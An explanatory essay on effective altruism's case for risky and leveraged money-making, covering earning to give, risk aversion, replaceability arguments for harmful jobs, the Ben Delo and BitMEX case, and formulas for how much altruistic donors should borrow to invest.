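# Effective altruism and the case for high-risk and leveraged money-making

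## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Effective altruism is a movement, and a set of ideas, about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given time or money. Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name in December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) by the philosopher William MacAskill, who was one of them. People in the movement pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and work on preventing pandemics, among many other things. They share a habit of comparing costs and results. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life.

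If a few thousand dollars can do that much, having more to give seems important. Some effective altruists went further and argued that a person who will give money away should take more financial risk with it than a person who will spend it. The mild form of this advice is to leave a salaried job for a startup, or to hold more shares and fewer bonds. Stronger forms include borrowing to invest, or staking nearly a whole fortune on one venture. Critics reply that this reasoning lets people excuse greed, recklessness or fraud.

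### The terms

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, a guide from the careers organisation best known for promoting the idea, uses the example of Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who worked at Google. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over thirteen years, aiming in most years to give as much as half of their income. About half went to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and Kaufman estimates that this half saved about 200 lives. 80,000 Hours adds that the job itself must be morally neutral or better. Earning to give does not require a gamble, as Kaufman earned his money from a salary.

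Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. GiveWell's *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics* (2024) introduces the idea with a raffle for a $10,000 car, with 500 tickets at $10 each. Each ticket has a 1 in 500 chance of winning, so its expected value is $20, which is $10 more than it costs, even though 499 of the 500 tickets will win nothing. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives saved.

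Spending on a cause has diminishing returns when each further dollar does less good than the last. A charity that hands out leaflets at colleges will visit the most promising colleges first, so its second million dollars does somewhat less good than its first. Returns on private spending usually diminish faster. For example, a second car adds much less to a person's life than the first.

Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how fast extra money loses value as a person gets richer. It is 0 if extra money keeps its full value, 1 if value follows the logarithm of wealth (so that every doubling adds the same amount of value), and higher if extra money loses value faster than that. Suppose someone with $100,000 can flip a fair coin that will either double the money or halve it. The average result is $125,000. At a relative risk aversion of 0, the flip is as good as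 $125,000 in hand. At 1, it is worth the $100,000 the person already has, and at 2 it is worth $80,000, so the person should refuse.

Leverage is the use of borrowed money, or of contracts with the same effect, which makes gains and losses larger than they would be on the investor's own money alone. An investor might put in $100, borrow $200 and buy $300 of shares. Before interest, the results would be as follows.

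| Change in share price | Shares worth | Left after repaying $200 | Change in the investor's own $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | $360 | $160 | Up 60% |
| Down 20% | $240 | $40 | Down 60% |
| Down one third | $200 | $0 | All gone |
| Down 40% | $180 | –$20 | All gone, and $20 still owing |

Without the loan, a fall of one third would have left the investor with about $67. In practice the trouble starts earlier. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on buying shares with a broker's loan, written by staff at the US securities regulator, explains that brokers must require the customer's own share of the holding to stay above at least 25%, and that they can sell the customer's shares without asking if it does not. On those terms the investor in the table would face a demand for more cash after a fall of only about 11%. (American rules would in fact stop a customer from opening this position with an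 ordinary broker's loan, since they cap the loan at half of the purchase price.)

Effective altruists also use "leverage" in a sense unrelated to debt. They call a job or donation "high-leverage" if a little effort or money does an unusual amount of good. Someone who spends $5,500 of savings on bednets has made a high-leverage donation without borrowing anything. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the movement discusses both, but an argument for one kind of leverage is not an argument for the other.

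### The argument in steps

1. A person deciding what to do with money meant for others should choose the option with the most expected good.
2. Donated money does good, if it goes to well-chosen causes.
3. The value of donated money falls slowly as the sum grows, much more slowly than the value of money that a person spends on himself or herself.
4. Riskier positions pay more on average than safe ones.
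5. So a person who will give the money away should accept more financial risk than a person who will spend it.

The conclusion is a comparison. It tells a donor to go further than a spender would, and leaves open how far.

Carl Shulman made an early version of the case in *Salary or startup?*, written for 80,000 Hours in 2012. He imagines Sam, a Google engineer who is tempted to start a company. A tenth pair of shoes does Sam little good, but a tenth donation can still vaccinate another child, so he can often treat a certain gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. Shulman suggests that Sam stop giving $10,000 out of his salary and plan instead to give, say, half of any proceeds from the company above $10 million.

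Shulman takes his figures from a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of American startups that had received venture capital. The average founding team received shares worth $9.2 million, although two thirds of the teams got less than $1 million. Hall and Woodward then calculated what guaranteed payment would be as good as that gamble. It was $2.0 million for a person with a relative risk aversion of 1, $0.9 million at 2, and $0.6 million at 3. So a founder who cares only about personal spending, and is as cautious as people usually are, should value the venture at perhaps a tenth of its average payoff. A founder who will give the money away can count nearly the whole average. Most startups never receive venture funding, so the true odds are worse for both founders, but the argument rests mainly on the gap between their valuations.

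Premise 1 is a claim about good done, and premise 3 turns it into advice about money. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, distinguishes between risk-neutrality about each. Someone who is risk-neutral about good done thinks a 50% chance of saving twenty lives is exactly as good as saving ten for certain. They can still be cautious with money, because each further dollar does less good. The site concludes that altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money, since returns to giving diminish much more slowly than returns to personal spending. It also notes that some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, defend caution about good done itself. Anyone persuaded by Buchak has a reason to reject premise 1.

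Long-run data support Premise 4, at least for whole markets. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025, against 1.6% for long-term bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills. A dollar in shares grew to $3,296 in real terms, and a dollar in bonds to $7.50. Shares did best in all 21 countries with unbroken records. In the same history, shares lost more than 70% of their real value several times.

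But this is evidence about market risk, which affects most investors at once. Independent risk affects one holding and is unrelated to other people's fortunes. Investors can avoid most of it by diversifying, so bearing it should earn them little or no extra return. Putting everything into one company's shares therefore adds a lot of risk without necessarily raising the average return. Founders are a partial exception, because they usually cannot sell most of their company and may need a higher payoff to make the venture worth starting.

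### Whether this is just utilitarianism

Premise 1 sounds like utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more well-being. Critics such as John Gray and Giles Fraser have treated effective altruism as roughly equivalent to it. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, call this a "category mistake". Utilitarianism is a claim about which acts are right, whereas effective altruism is a project that people with different moral views can take up for part of their lives.

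MacAskill lists three differences between effective altruism and utilitarianism. Effective altruism does not require people to give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, as utilitarianism does. It has a norm against the utilitarian reasoning that a good enough result justifies any means. It also allows people to care about equality or give extra weight to the worst off, while utilitarianism counts only total well-being. Pummer and MacAskill go further and include the limit on means in their definition of effective altruism, under which one tries to do the most good "without violating constraints". Philosophers call these limits side constraints. They are moral rules, such as not stealing, that a good outcome does not entitle one to break. For an effective altruist who accepts side constraints, premise 1 ranks only the permissible options.

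In a 2017 survey of effective altruists that MacAskill cites, 52.8% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism. Another 21.7% chose a rival view, mostly some other theory that judges acts by their consequences, and about a quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. The sample was not random, and MacAskill met one respondent who had misunderstood the term "utilitarianism". A psychological study, *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*, found that effective altruists endorsed utilitarian principles more strongly than a control group did, including the principle that it can be right to harm some people in order to help others. MacAskill and Pummer are right about the definition, but people who call themselves effective altruists may still not keep to the constraints, and critics of the argument for risk mostly worry about what those people will do.

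### Where the argument can fail

The argument depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Shulman's version applies only so long as Sam's gifts "don't become huge relative to the cause". Brian Tomasik (2013), in *When Should Altruists Be Financially Risk-Averse?*, guesses that $1 billion would do no more than about 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because one person cannot find and vet hundreds of excellent charities. This is still a gentle decline. If value rises as a fixed power of the sum, it corresponds to a relative risk aversion of at least 0.10 to 0.17, far closer to 0 than to 1. 80,000 Hours guesses that returns are logarithmic for a cause as a whole, which would call for much more caution. In the comments on a later essay, *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy disputes the idea that returns fall even faster than that.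 None of these people claims to have measured the rate well. For a tiny charity with few funders, Tomasik reverses the advice, because the first money decides whether the project gets started.

Even a small donor has reason to be wary of market risk, because other donors lose money in the same downturns and give less. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, began with the thought that small donors are exempt, since one person's gifts hardly change what a large cause has to spend, but then found something "fishy" in it. Tomasik reports that gifts to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–2009, while the market fell by 38%. A donor who holds the same shares as everyone else will therefore be poor in the years when charities are short of money and a dollar does the most good. The strength of this objection depends on how fast returns diminish for all donors together, however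 little one donor gives. It does not apply to independent risk, such as the chance that one's own startup fails, which is the case Shulman had in mind. Christiano and Tomasik both still favour risky investments, Christiano because shares have paid so much more than safe assets, and Tomasik because a charity's returns diminish less steeply than a person's.

A 1 in 10 chance of $10,000 has the same expected value as a sure $1,000 only if the other nine outcomes do no harm. If each of them did harm equivalent to losing $1,200 of donations, the expected value would be $1,000 minus $1,080, or -$80, and the gamble would be worse than doing nothing. Debt can cause such harm, as the last row of the table shows, and so can a scandal that damages the charities a donor supports.

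None of the premises is about whose money is at stake. In Shulman's story, Sam risks his own savings and career. With a loan, the lender is exposed as well, and if the investor in the table cannot find the missing $20, the lender loses it. A donor who counts only the gifts he or she might make leaves out that loss, which can be enormous. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, billions of dollars of its customers' money was missing. Including the loss corrects the calculation, but for anyone who accepts a side constraint against stealing, gambling with other people's deposits is unacceptable whatever the calculation shows.

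Finally, the motive may not be what the person says it is. A greedy trader can make a sound argument, but premise 2 is about donated money, so the premise doesn't apply if the money never reaches a charity. Sincere motives can also change. 80,000 Hours warns that altruistic goals can fade in a rich workplace, and that people who make very large sums may be tempted to act unethically to protect them. It recommends public pledges and advisers who are willing to object. Rationalisation, or giving a reason for conduct that in fact has another motive, is easier to check for in some donors than others. Kaufman and Wise publish their income and donations, while a founder who promises to give after the next success can delay providing evidence for years.

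## The trader who gives away a salary

A trader who donates part of a salary avoids most of the financial risk that the argument for high-risk money-making involves. The firm puts up the money, and a trader who has a bad year loses a bonus or a job. Critics of this case object mainly to the work itself, because some work in finance harms others.

The philosopher Peter Singer supplied the starting point in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He argued that people who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything comparably important, ought to do it. Someone who would muddy their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also pay to save a child abroad. In a 2015 book, *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer praised a former student, Matt Wage, who passed up graduate study at Oxford for a job at a Wall Street trading firm and was soon giving away about half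 of his pay. (Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded FTX, also started out as a donating trader, at Jane Street.)

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) developed a general argument about this kind of choice and defended two claims. His Weak Claim is that an altruist will typically do better by earning more in a "morally innocuous" job and giving the money away than by working for a charity. His Strong Claim is that a better-paid but "morally controversial" job is often preferable to a worse-paid innocuous one, if the money goes to charity. A career is morally controversial if there is typically a strong moral reason against it that does not depend on the overall results. MacAskill's examples include working for an oil company, working in the arms industry, and speculating on wheat in ways that make its price swing, which hurts the poor.

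### What the donations add

MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year. She could instead take a job paying an average of $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. Her donations would pay for two charity doctors, one to do the work she would have done and one more. She could also choose which charity to fund, and MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If the evidence changes in ten years, she can redirect her donations much more easily than a doctor can change fields.

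Replaceability is another argument for the well-paid job. Many people apply for charity jobs, so if Sophie turns hers down, someone nearly as good will take it. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. Most of her donations, however, would not be made without her, since whoever took the well-paid job in her place would probably give away very little.

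MacAskill multiplies these advantages together, using guesses he considers conservative. He assumes that a typical graduate's donations could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway. On these guesses, donating is 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as good as taking the charity job.

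Much of the factor of 40 comes from the assumed gap between charities. It falls to 4 for a graduate who could get a job at one of the best charities. Even that figure depends on the charity finding two more people worth hiring, and 80,000 Hours (2015) reported that effective altruist organisations generally found it harder to get good people than money.

### Choosing a riskier career

If the size of the donations matters this much, a steady salary may not be the best way to fund them. This was Carl Shulman's point in his 2012 essay for 80,000 Hours about Sam, the Google engineer tempted by a startup. In Hall and Woodward's data, a small number of companies produced nearly all of the founders' gains:

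| Value of the founders' shares (2006 dollars) | Share of companies | Share of all founders' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |

Sam could keep his job and give $10,000 a year, or about $41,000 over the 49 months that the median startup in the data took to reach a sale, a flotation or failure. Or he could leave to start a company and promise to give half of any proceeds above $10 million. If he were the only founder, and his company had the same odds as those in the table, he would give nothing about 87% of the time, but his average donation would be about $3.6 million before tax. Even if he had only a 1 in 50 chance of attracting venture capital, the average would be about $71,000, which is still more than he would give from his salary.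 Founders usually share a company, so the true figures are lower. In a follow-up study, the average for each founder was $5.8 million, including salary.

Sam bears most of the cost of this bet himself. He will probably spend years earning less than Google would have paid him, and he may lose his savings. Charities lose only the $41,000 they would otherwise have received. Shulman's plan protects Sam in one way by letting him keep the first $10 million and promise only money that would add little to his own life. But Sam has only one career, so he can't average his results over a hundred. He could reasonably be nearly risk-neutral about the money he will donate and cautious about the money he will live on. Shulman accepts that some people will prefer stability or have skills that suit a safer profession.

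Other effective altruists have found further drawbacks. *Should earners-to-give work at startups* puts the correlation between the startup market and shares at 0.7. Any one company can fail for its own reasons, but startups as a group tend to do badly when other donors are also poorer. The essay still concludes that more people who earn to give should consider working at them. Risky careers also concentrate donations among a few lucky winners. In an example from *Does it make sense for EAs to be more risk-seeking*, total donations roughly triple, but the amount donated per hour of thought about where to give rises about twelvefold. Winners could fix this fairly easily by committing in advance to a fund, or by letting the less lucky donors allocate some of the money.

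### If someone else would have done the job

So far the donor's work has been harmless. To defend the Strong Claim, MacAskill applies replaceability to harm as well. On this view, a trader's effect is the good done by the donations, plus the harm that a replacement would have done, minus the harm that the trader does. If the two harms are equal, they cancel, and only the good done by the donations is left.

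If Sophie turns down an engineering job at an oil company, for example, someone else will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide. So taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. MacAskill compares this with a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one who would have died anyway. Williams used the case to attack utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably shoot.

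A wheat speculator is harder to defend. She will make different trades from her replacement, so she will hurt some people who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill replies that she does not intend the harm, which is a side effect of making money to give away. If she does less harm than her replacement would have, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an arms factory to end a war, knowing that some civilians will die. MacAskill thinks this can be right only if the benefit is much larger than the harm, so killing 100 civilians to save 101 would not be acceptable.

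MacAskill suggests that an altruistic trader might avoid the most damaging trades. But those could also be the most profitable, and she took the job for the money. Firms also usually hire the candidate they expect to perform best, so the person hired in her place would probably have been a bit worse at the job and, if the job is harmful, may have done less harm.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can work out what would have happened otherwise. Todd (2012), one of the founders of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that replacements come in chains. The person who would have taken Sophie's job takes a different one, which pushes a third person somewhere else, and so on. A full analysis has to count the effects at every step.

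Todd retracted part of 80,000 Hours' earlier advice in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer that loses its first choice sometimes hires nobody. Even when it hires someone else, the replaceability argument shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, and the reduction may be modest: "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." Todd admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised, partly because the same mistake may have put people off useful jobs at charities.

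However, the case for an ordinary finance job can hold even if nobody else would have filled it. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers someone who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimates that each dollar donated there does as much good as $80 given to random Americans, so the donations are worth about $4 million a year on that scale. One rough estimate of the damage an average finance worker does to the American economy is $70,000 a year. By these estimates, the good is more than 50 times the harm.

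This depends on choosing the charity well. If the same trader gave the $50,000 to a cause that did no more good per dollar than handing money to random Americans, the harm would exceed the good. The $70,000 is also an average across a huge industry. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that many of the bank executives who oversaw bad lending before the 2008 financial crisis did more harm than their donations could have made up for.

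### Complicity and integrity

Many people think a job can be wrong even if it does more good than harm. 80,000 Hours says in its discussion of replaceability that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. A person who joins a harmful business takes part in the harm, even if the business would have carried on without them.

MacAskill answers with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save about 1,200 Jews, and is widely admired for it. MacAskill argues that any objection to harmful careers must explain why Schindler acted well. I think this is easier to explain than he suggests. Schindler sabotaged the enterprise he had joined by deliberately running his factories badly, and he acted in an emergency, with few other ways to save those people. A wheat trader who deliberately traded badly would soon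 lose the job, and wheat traders can usually choose other well-paid careers.

Williams raised a different worry with the case of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, a more zealous person will take the job and produce more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this but thinks few donors are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep objection to finance, and some are still working out what their commitments are. Others are mistaken about what their commitments rule out. A climate campaigner may recoil from an oil job only because oil workers usually make climate change worse, and that reason no longer applies if the campaigner's donations would do more to prevent it. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but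 did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by doing the work than he would have by refusing it.

The reply works for people who care only about how much harm there is in the world, but not for people committed to keeping out of a certain kind of business. George already knows that his refusal will mean more weapons, so he isn't mistaken about the facts. And if young people are still forming their commitments, working on a trading floor may influence what those commitments become. MacAskill recognises the risk of corruption, and recommends announcing one's plans publicly or even signing a legally binding deed to give. 80,000 Hours says it was very worried about this at the start, but has since seen many people stick to their plans.

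Another objection is that the donor supports an economic system that keeps people poor, and then gives back a small part of the proceeds. MacAskill agrees that something is badly wrong with the distribution of wealth. His argument works only because the richest tenth of the world's people hold 85% of its wealth and mostly keep it, and he says that donors should try to create a world where the argument no longer applies. They could even give to anti-capitalist causes. 80,000 Hours adds that giving away 20% or 50% of one's income is a sign of dissatisfaction with the system, though it advises people who think the system is very bad to weigh any support their job would give it.

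One trader's job probably does very little to support capitalism. A movement that encourages many graduates to go into finance could have a larger effect, including on the movement itself. 80,000 Hours concedes that effective altruism's association with finance has put some people off joining, and that this could have done more harm than good.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

When 80,000 Hours started, it heavily promoted earning to give, a simple and provocative idea that journalists liked. In July 2015 MacAskill published a post saying that this may have been a mistake. He and three others on the team had each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. Their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. The reasons 80,000 Hours gave for the low figures included a shortage of good staff and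 the plans of the foundation Good Ventures, which intended to spend billions of dollars and needed people who could spend it well. MacAskill added that the share should be higher for people who think cash transfers to the very poor are among the best ways to help.

Hurford disagreed, arguing in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people* that a figure closer to 50%, or even 80%, might be right for the movement as a whole.

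80,000 Hours first published its detailed guidance on harmful jobs in June 2017 and has since updated it to mention the fraud charges against Bankman-Fried. The organization now advises by default against any job that does serious direct harm, even when the aim is to do more good overall. It argues that such a job may violate people's rights, and that even someone who cares only about consequences should allow for the chance that rights violations matter in themselves. The job can also damage the worker's character and the reputation of any movement they belong to. 80,000 Hours adds that people who expect their donations to outweigh the harm are probably too optimistic, especially if they also stand to gain money or status, and that there is usually a similar but harmless job that pays almost as well.

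MacAskill co-wrote this guidance, which differs greatly from his Strong Claim. Schindler is now an "extreme example" of an exception. Weapons development, which would have counted as merely controversial in 2013, is on a tentative list of jobs whose harms are probably too great to make up for with donations. The list also includes marketing for gambling and payday loans, and activities that make financial firms highly risky.

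As a rough guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that a harmful job could still be justified if its benefits were 100 times as large as its harms, though people with different moral views might put the figure at 10 or 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, or the people who lose out have consented to the risk, benefits two to five times as large as the harms may be enough. The average finance worker who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation does more than 50 times as much good as harm, so whether the job is justified depends on its details. A hedge fund that beats other informed investors is like a friend who wins at poker, because the losers accepted the risk, but a lender who hides the risks of a mortgage is deceiving the customer. 80,000 Hours rules out such deception, as well as fraud or theft while earning to give.

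The current page on earning to give says it is not typically the best way to have an impact. Jeff Kaufman, the page's main example, left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics, and now expects to do more good through his work than through his donations. 80,000 Hours is more hesitant about trying to become extremely rich, and is "unsure how much to recommend" it. Rare, enormous successes made Shulman's numbers so attractive, but very large fortunes also bring the most temptation.

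### Ben Delo and BitMEX

Ben Delo made that kind of fortune by selling leverage to other people. In 2014 he co-founded BitMEX, an exchange where customers could bet on the price of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. According to a 2020 complaint by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, BitMEX offered leverage of up to 100 to 1 and had earned more than $1 billion in fees. At 100 to 1, a 1% price move against a customer is enough to wipe out their stake.

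By 2019 Delo was a prominent donor. In *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist*, Gunther (2019) reported that Delo had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, and wanted to protect humanity's long-term future. MacAskill, whom Delo had met through a childhood friend, inspired him. Delo gave seed funding to MacAskill's Forethought Foundation and agreed to fund 80,000 Hours.

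Delo does not seem to have founded BitMEX in order to give. Karnofsky (2019) writes in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo's first contact with the effective altruism community was the non-profit Effective Giving UK, and Delo told Gunther in 2019 that he had been working with it for over a year. By then BitMEX had existed for several years. His case is therefore poor evidence that earning to give leads people into bad businesses, but better evidence about whether later donations can make up for how someone made the money.

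American prosecutors charged Delo in 2020, and in February 2022 he pleaded guilty to wilfully failing to set up an anti-money-laundering programme. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* that BitMEX had in effect become "a money laundering platform". Delo had let one American customer keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and falsified the record of where that customer lived. He agreed to pay $10 million. A judge sentenced him to probation, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025).

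Replaceability does little to excuse this. Other exchanges might well have sold the same leverage if BitMEX had not, but a founder has more control than a junior trader over how a company operates. The customers' consent does little to excuse it either. Someone who knowingly bets with 100-to-1 leverage has arguably accepted the risk of losing, but the victims of a theft have not agreed to let an exchange launder the proceeds.

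Some customers now dispute that the game was fair. Geoghegan (2026), in *Reform mega-donor Ben Delo named in Bitcoin “theft” lawsuit*, describes a class action filed in New York in July 2026 against BitMEX, Delo and his co-founders. When a leveraged bet went badly, BitMEX closed it automatically and put any surplus into its own insurance fund. The plaintiffs allege that it closed positions too early and kept Bitcoin that belonged to customers. They also allege that an internal trading desk could see customers' supposedly private positions. If so, the poker comparison fails, because one player could see the other's cards. BitMEX calls the claims "spurious", and the defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case. The exchange stopped trading in September 2026.

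Open Philanthropy had expected Delo to start by giving about $5 million a year. Karnofsky says in an update to the announcement that Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after the charges and never received any of his money. It had already told a few grantees that Delo would pay part of their grants, and its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, covered the whole cost.

Delo has continued to give, but with different priorities. Black Country Radio's *Ben Delo and Christopher Harborne* (2026) lists maths education, academic freedom, the Commonwealth and neurodiversity among his causes, and he has given £44 million to the political party Reform UK this year. MacAskill saw the donor's ability to always switch to a better cause as an advantage of earning to give. But the donor also decides which cause is better, and people who encouraged someone to get rich for one cause have no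 claim on the money if he later prefers another.

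## The donor who borrows to invest

BitMEX's customers used leverage of up to 100 to 1 to speculate for their own benefit. Some effective altruists have recommended that donors use much less leverage, borrowing money to buy shares and giving away the proceeds. This is the easiest kind of leverage to defend morally, because the savings belong to the donor, the loan is legal and the lender has agreed to its terms. If the investment fails, the donor loses money and some charities miss out on gifts. The main questions are whether borrowing would do more good and how much to borrow.

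### One formula and one disputed number

Most of the people in this debate use a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969. It gives the share of their wealth that investors should hold in a risky asset, such as a fund of shares, if they keep the rest somewhere safe:

share of wealth = (expected return − safe rate) ÷ (relative risk aversion × variance)

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and variance is its square. A result above 1 means the investor should borrow. The formula has this shape because each extra dollar in shares adds the same expected return, while the harm from risk grows with the square of the holding, so beyond some point the added harm from another dollar in shares exceeds the added return.

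If relative risk aversion is η, multiplying the money spent by m multiplies the value of one more dollar by m^−η. Doubling the money leaves the next dollar worth 71% as much when η is 0.5, half as much when η is 1, a quarter as much when η is 2, and an eighth as much when η is 3.

Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 16%. The investor divides 0.05 by the variance, 0.0256, to get 1.95, then divides that by their relative risk aversion.

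| Relative risk aversion | Shares held, as a multiple of wealth | Someone with $100,000 would | Average return above the safe rate | Median growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | borrow about $291,000 | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.95 | borrow about $95,000 | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.98 | keep about $2,000 safe | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.65 | keep about $35,000 safe | 3.3% | 2.7% |

The investment in the first row beats the safe asset by nearly 20 percentage points a year on average, but half the time it does no better, because a small number of enormous wins produce the whole gain. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 should still choose it, while someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 should not borrow at all.

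People in this debate mostly use similar figures for the stock market, so they disagree mainly about the number in the first column. Economists usually find that this number is well above 1 for people spending on themselves. If it is below 1 for money given to charity, donors should borrow heavily to invest.

### Why being a small donor is not enough

It seems that a single donor's risk aversion about money should be close to 0, since one donor gives only a tiny part of what a large cause receives. In a 2020 essay on leverage, Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, imagines a cause with $1 billion and logarithmic returns to its spending. A donor with a negligible share of the total can take a 50% chance of $2 million. The gamble is as good as a certain $999,500, just below its expected value of $1 million, so the donor should be almost risk-neutral.

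Paul Christiano gave up this reasoning in 2013 because it holds only if everyone else's gifts stay the same, but people who are 50% richer tend to give about 50% more. He also explained why investors' fortunes move together. Two people whose portfolios are imperfectly correlated can both reduce their risk by swapping halves, and if everyone makes such trades, they all end up with similar portfolios.

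Suppose other donors have $1 billion for a cause whose relative risk aversion is 1. A small donor with $1 million can keep the money in cash or bet it on a coin flip that will either double or halve it. The table gives the expected good done, where 1.00 is the good that $1 million does when the cause has $1 billion.

| What the other donors do | Small donor keeps cash | Small donor takes the flip |
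|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in cash | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Put half their money on the same flip | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Put all their money on the same flip | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The donor is equally small in every row, but the best choice depends on what the other donors hold. If they have all bet on heads, a dollar is worth four times as much after tails, and only a donor who held cash still has the full million to give. A bet on a separate coin would be worth 25% more than cash in every row. A small donor can therefore be nearly risk-neutral about independent risk, but for market risk the donor should consider what all the cause's funders together ought to hold and move the total closer to that.

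Christiano thought this still favoured shares. They had earned at least 3 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, which made them a "slam-dunk" for a donor with a relative risk aversion of 1. He considered 1 a cautious figure for charitable projects. He also suspected that other altruists invested as timidly as everyone else, in which case a small donor could hold only shares and leave the bonds to them.

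### The cases for borrowing

Brian Tomasik's guess about how slowly a charity's returns diminish corresponds to a relative risk aversion of as little as 0.10 to 0.17, which would justify borrowing heavily to buy shares. At 0.17, the formula above gives a holding of 11.5 times the donor's wealth, and a 9% fall in share prices would then wipe the donor out. Tomasik does not recommend anything close to this. In his guide to leverage, he calls it a reasonable choice for some people, but tells them to use only money they can afford to lose and warns that leverage usually lowers the median result even as it raises the average. The guide includes a simulation with a volatility of 22%, which he later decided was too pessimistic. Using 22% instead of 16% cuts the ideal holding at a relative risk aversion of 1 from 1.95 times wealth to 1.03.

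Tomasik also thinks that donors should first decide whether to invest at all, when they could give the money away now. He planned to donate most of his future earnings immediately and invest only some of the rest with leverage. (Dickens came back to the same question in October 2026, in a post on giving now or later for AI safety in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore.)

Irlam (2017), in *Asset Allocation*, assumes a relative risk aversion of 1 to 4, about the same as an ordinary person's, but arrives at a portfolio of roughly 300% shares because he estimates that only 10–40% of the spending on a cause moves with the investments that altruists would choose. For one donor among many, the risk aversion to use in the formula is roughly the donor's relative risk aversion multiplied by that fraction. At the midpoints of both ranges, this is 2.5 × 25% = 0.625, and a 5% premium with 16% volatility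 then gives a shareholding of 3.1 times wealth.

Irlam's main evidence for the low fraction is that American shares fell by 57% in 2007–2009, while living standards among the poor in Africa and Asia did not halve. This is a good reason to think their needs rose much less than markets fell. But the fraction also depends on what other donors do, and they may be hit much harder than the poor. In 2008–2009, gifts to Yale fell about three quarters as much as the market. With a fraction of three quarters, a donor with a relative risk aversion of 2.5 would invest only about 1.04 times their wealth, and so borrow almost nothing.

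Dickens's 2020 essay is the most detailed case for leverage. He concludes that altruists should probably invest between two and three dollars for each dollar of their own, and perhaps much more, before allowing for practical problems. He tries to estimate relative risk aversion separately for each cause:

- **Cash transfers to the poor.** The millionth-poorest person in the world has almost as little as the poorest, so a charity that hands out cash can spend a great deal before its returns fall much. Dickens puts relative risk aversion near 0 for anyone with less than a few hundred billion dollars.
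- **Better health programmes.** He asks how much money would have to go into the best programmes before they became no better than cash. If they are now 10 times as good, donors have already spent $1 trillion on them, and another $100 billion would use them up, relative risk aversion is ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 24. If there is room for another $1 trillion, it is 3.3. If donors have so far spent only $100 billion and there is room for $1 trillion more, it is about 1.
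- **Farm animal welfare.** One of his models treats farmed animals as extremely poor people, which gives a number near 0. Another repeats the calculation for health programmes and can give a much higher one.
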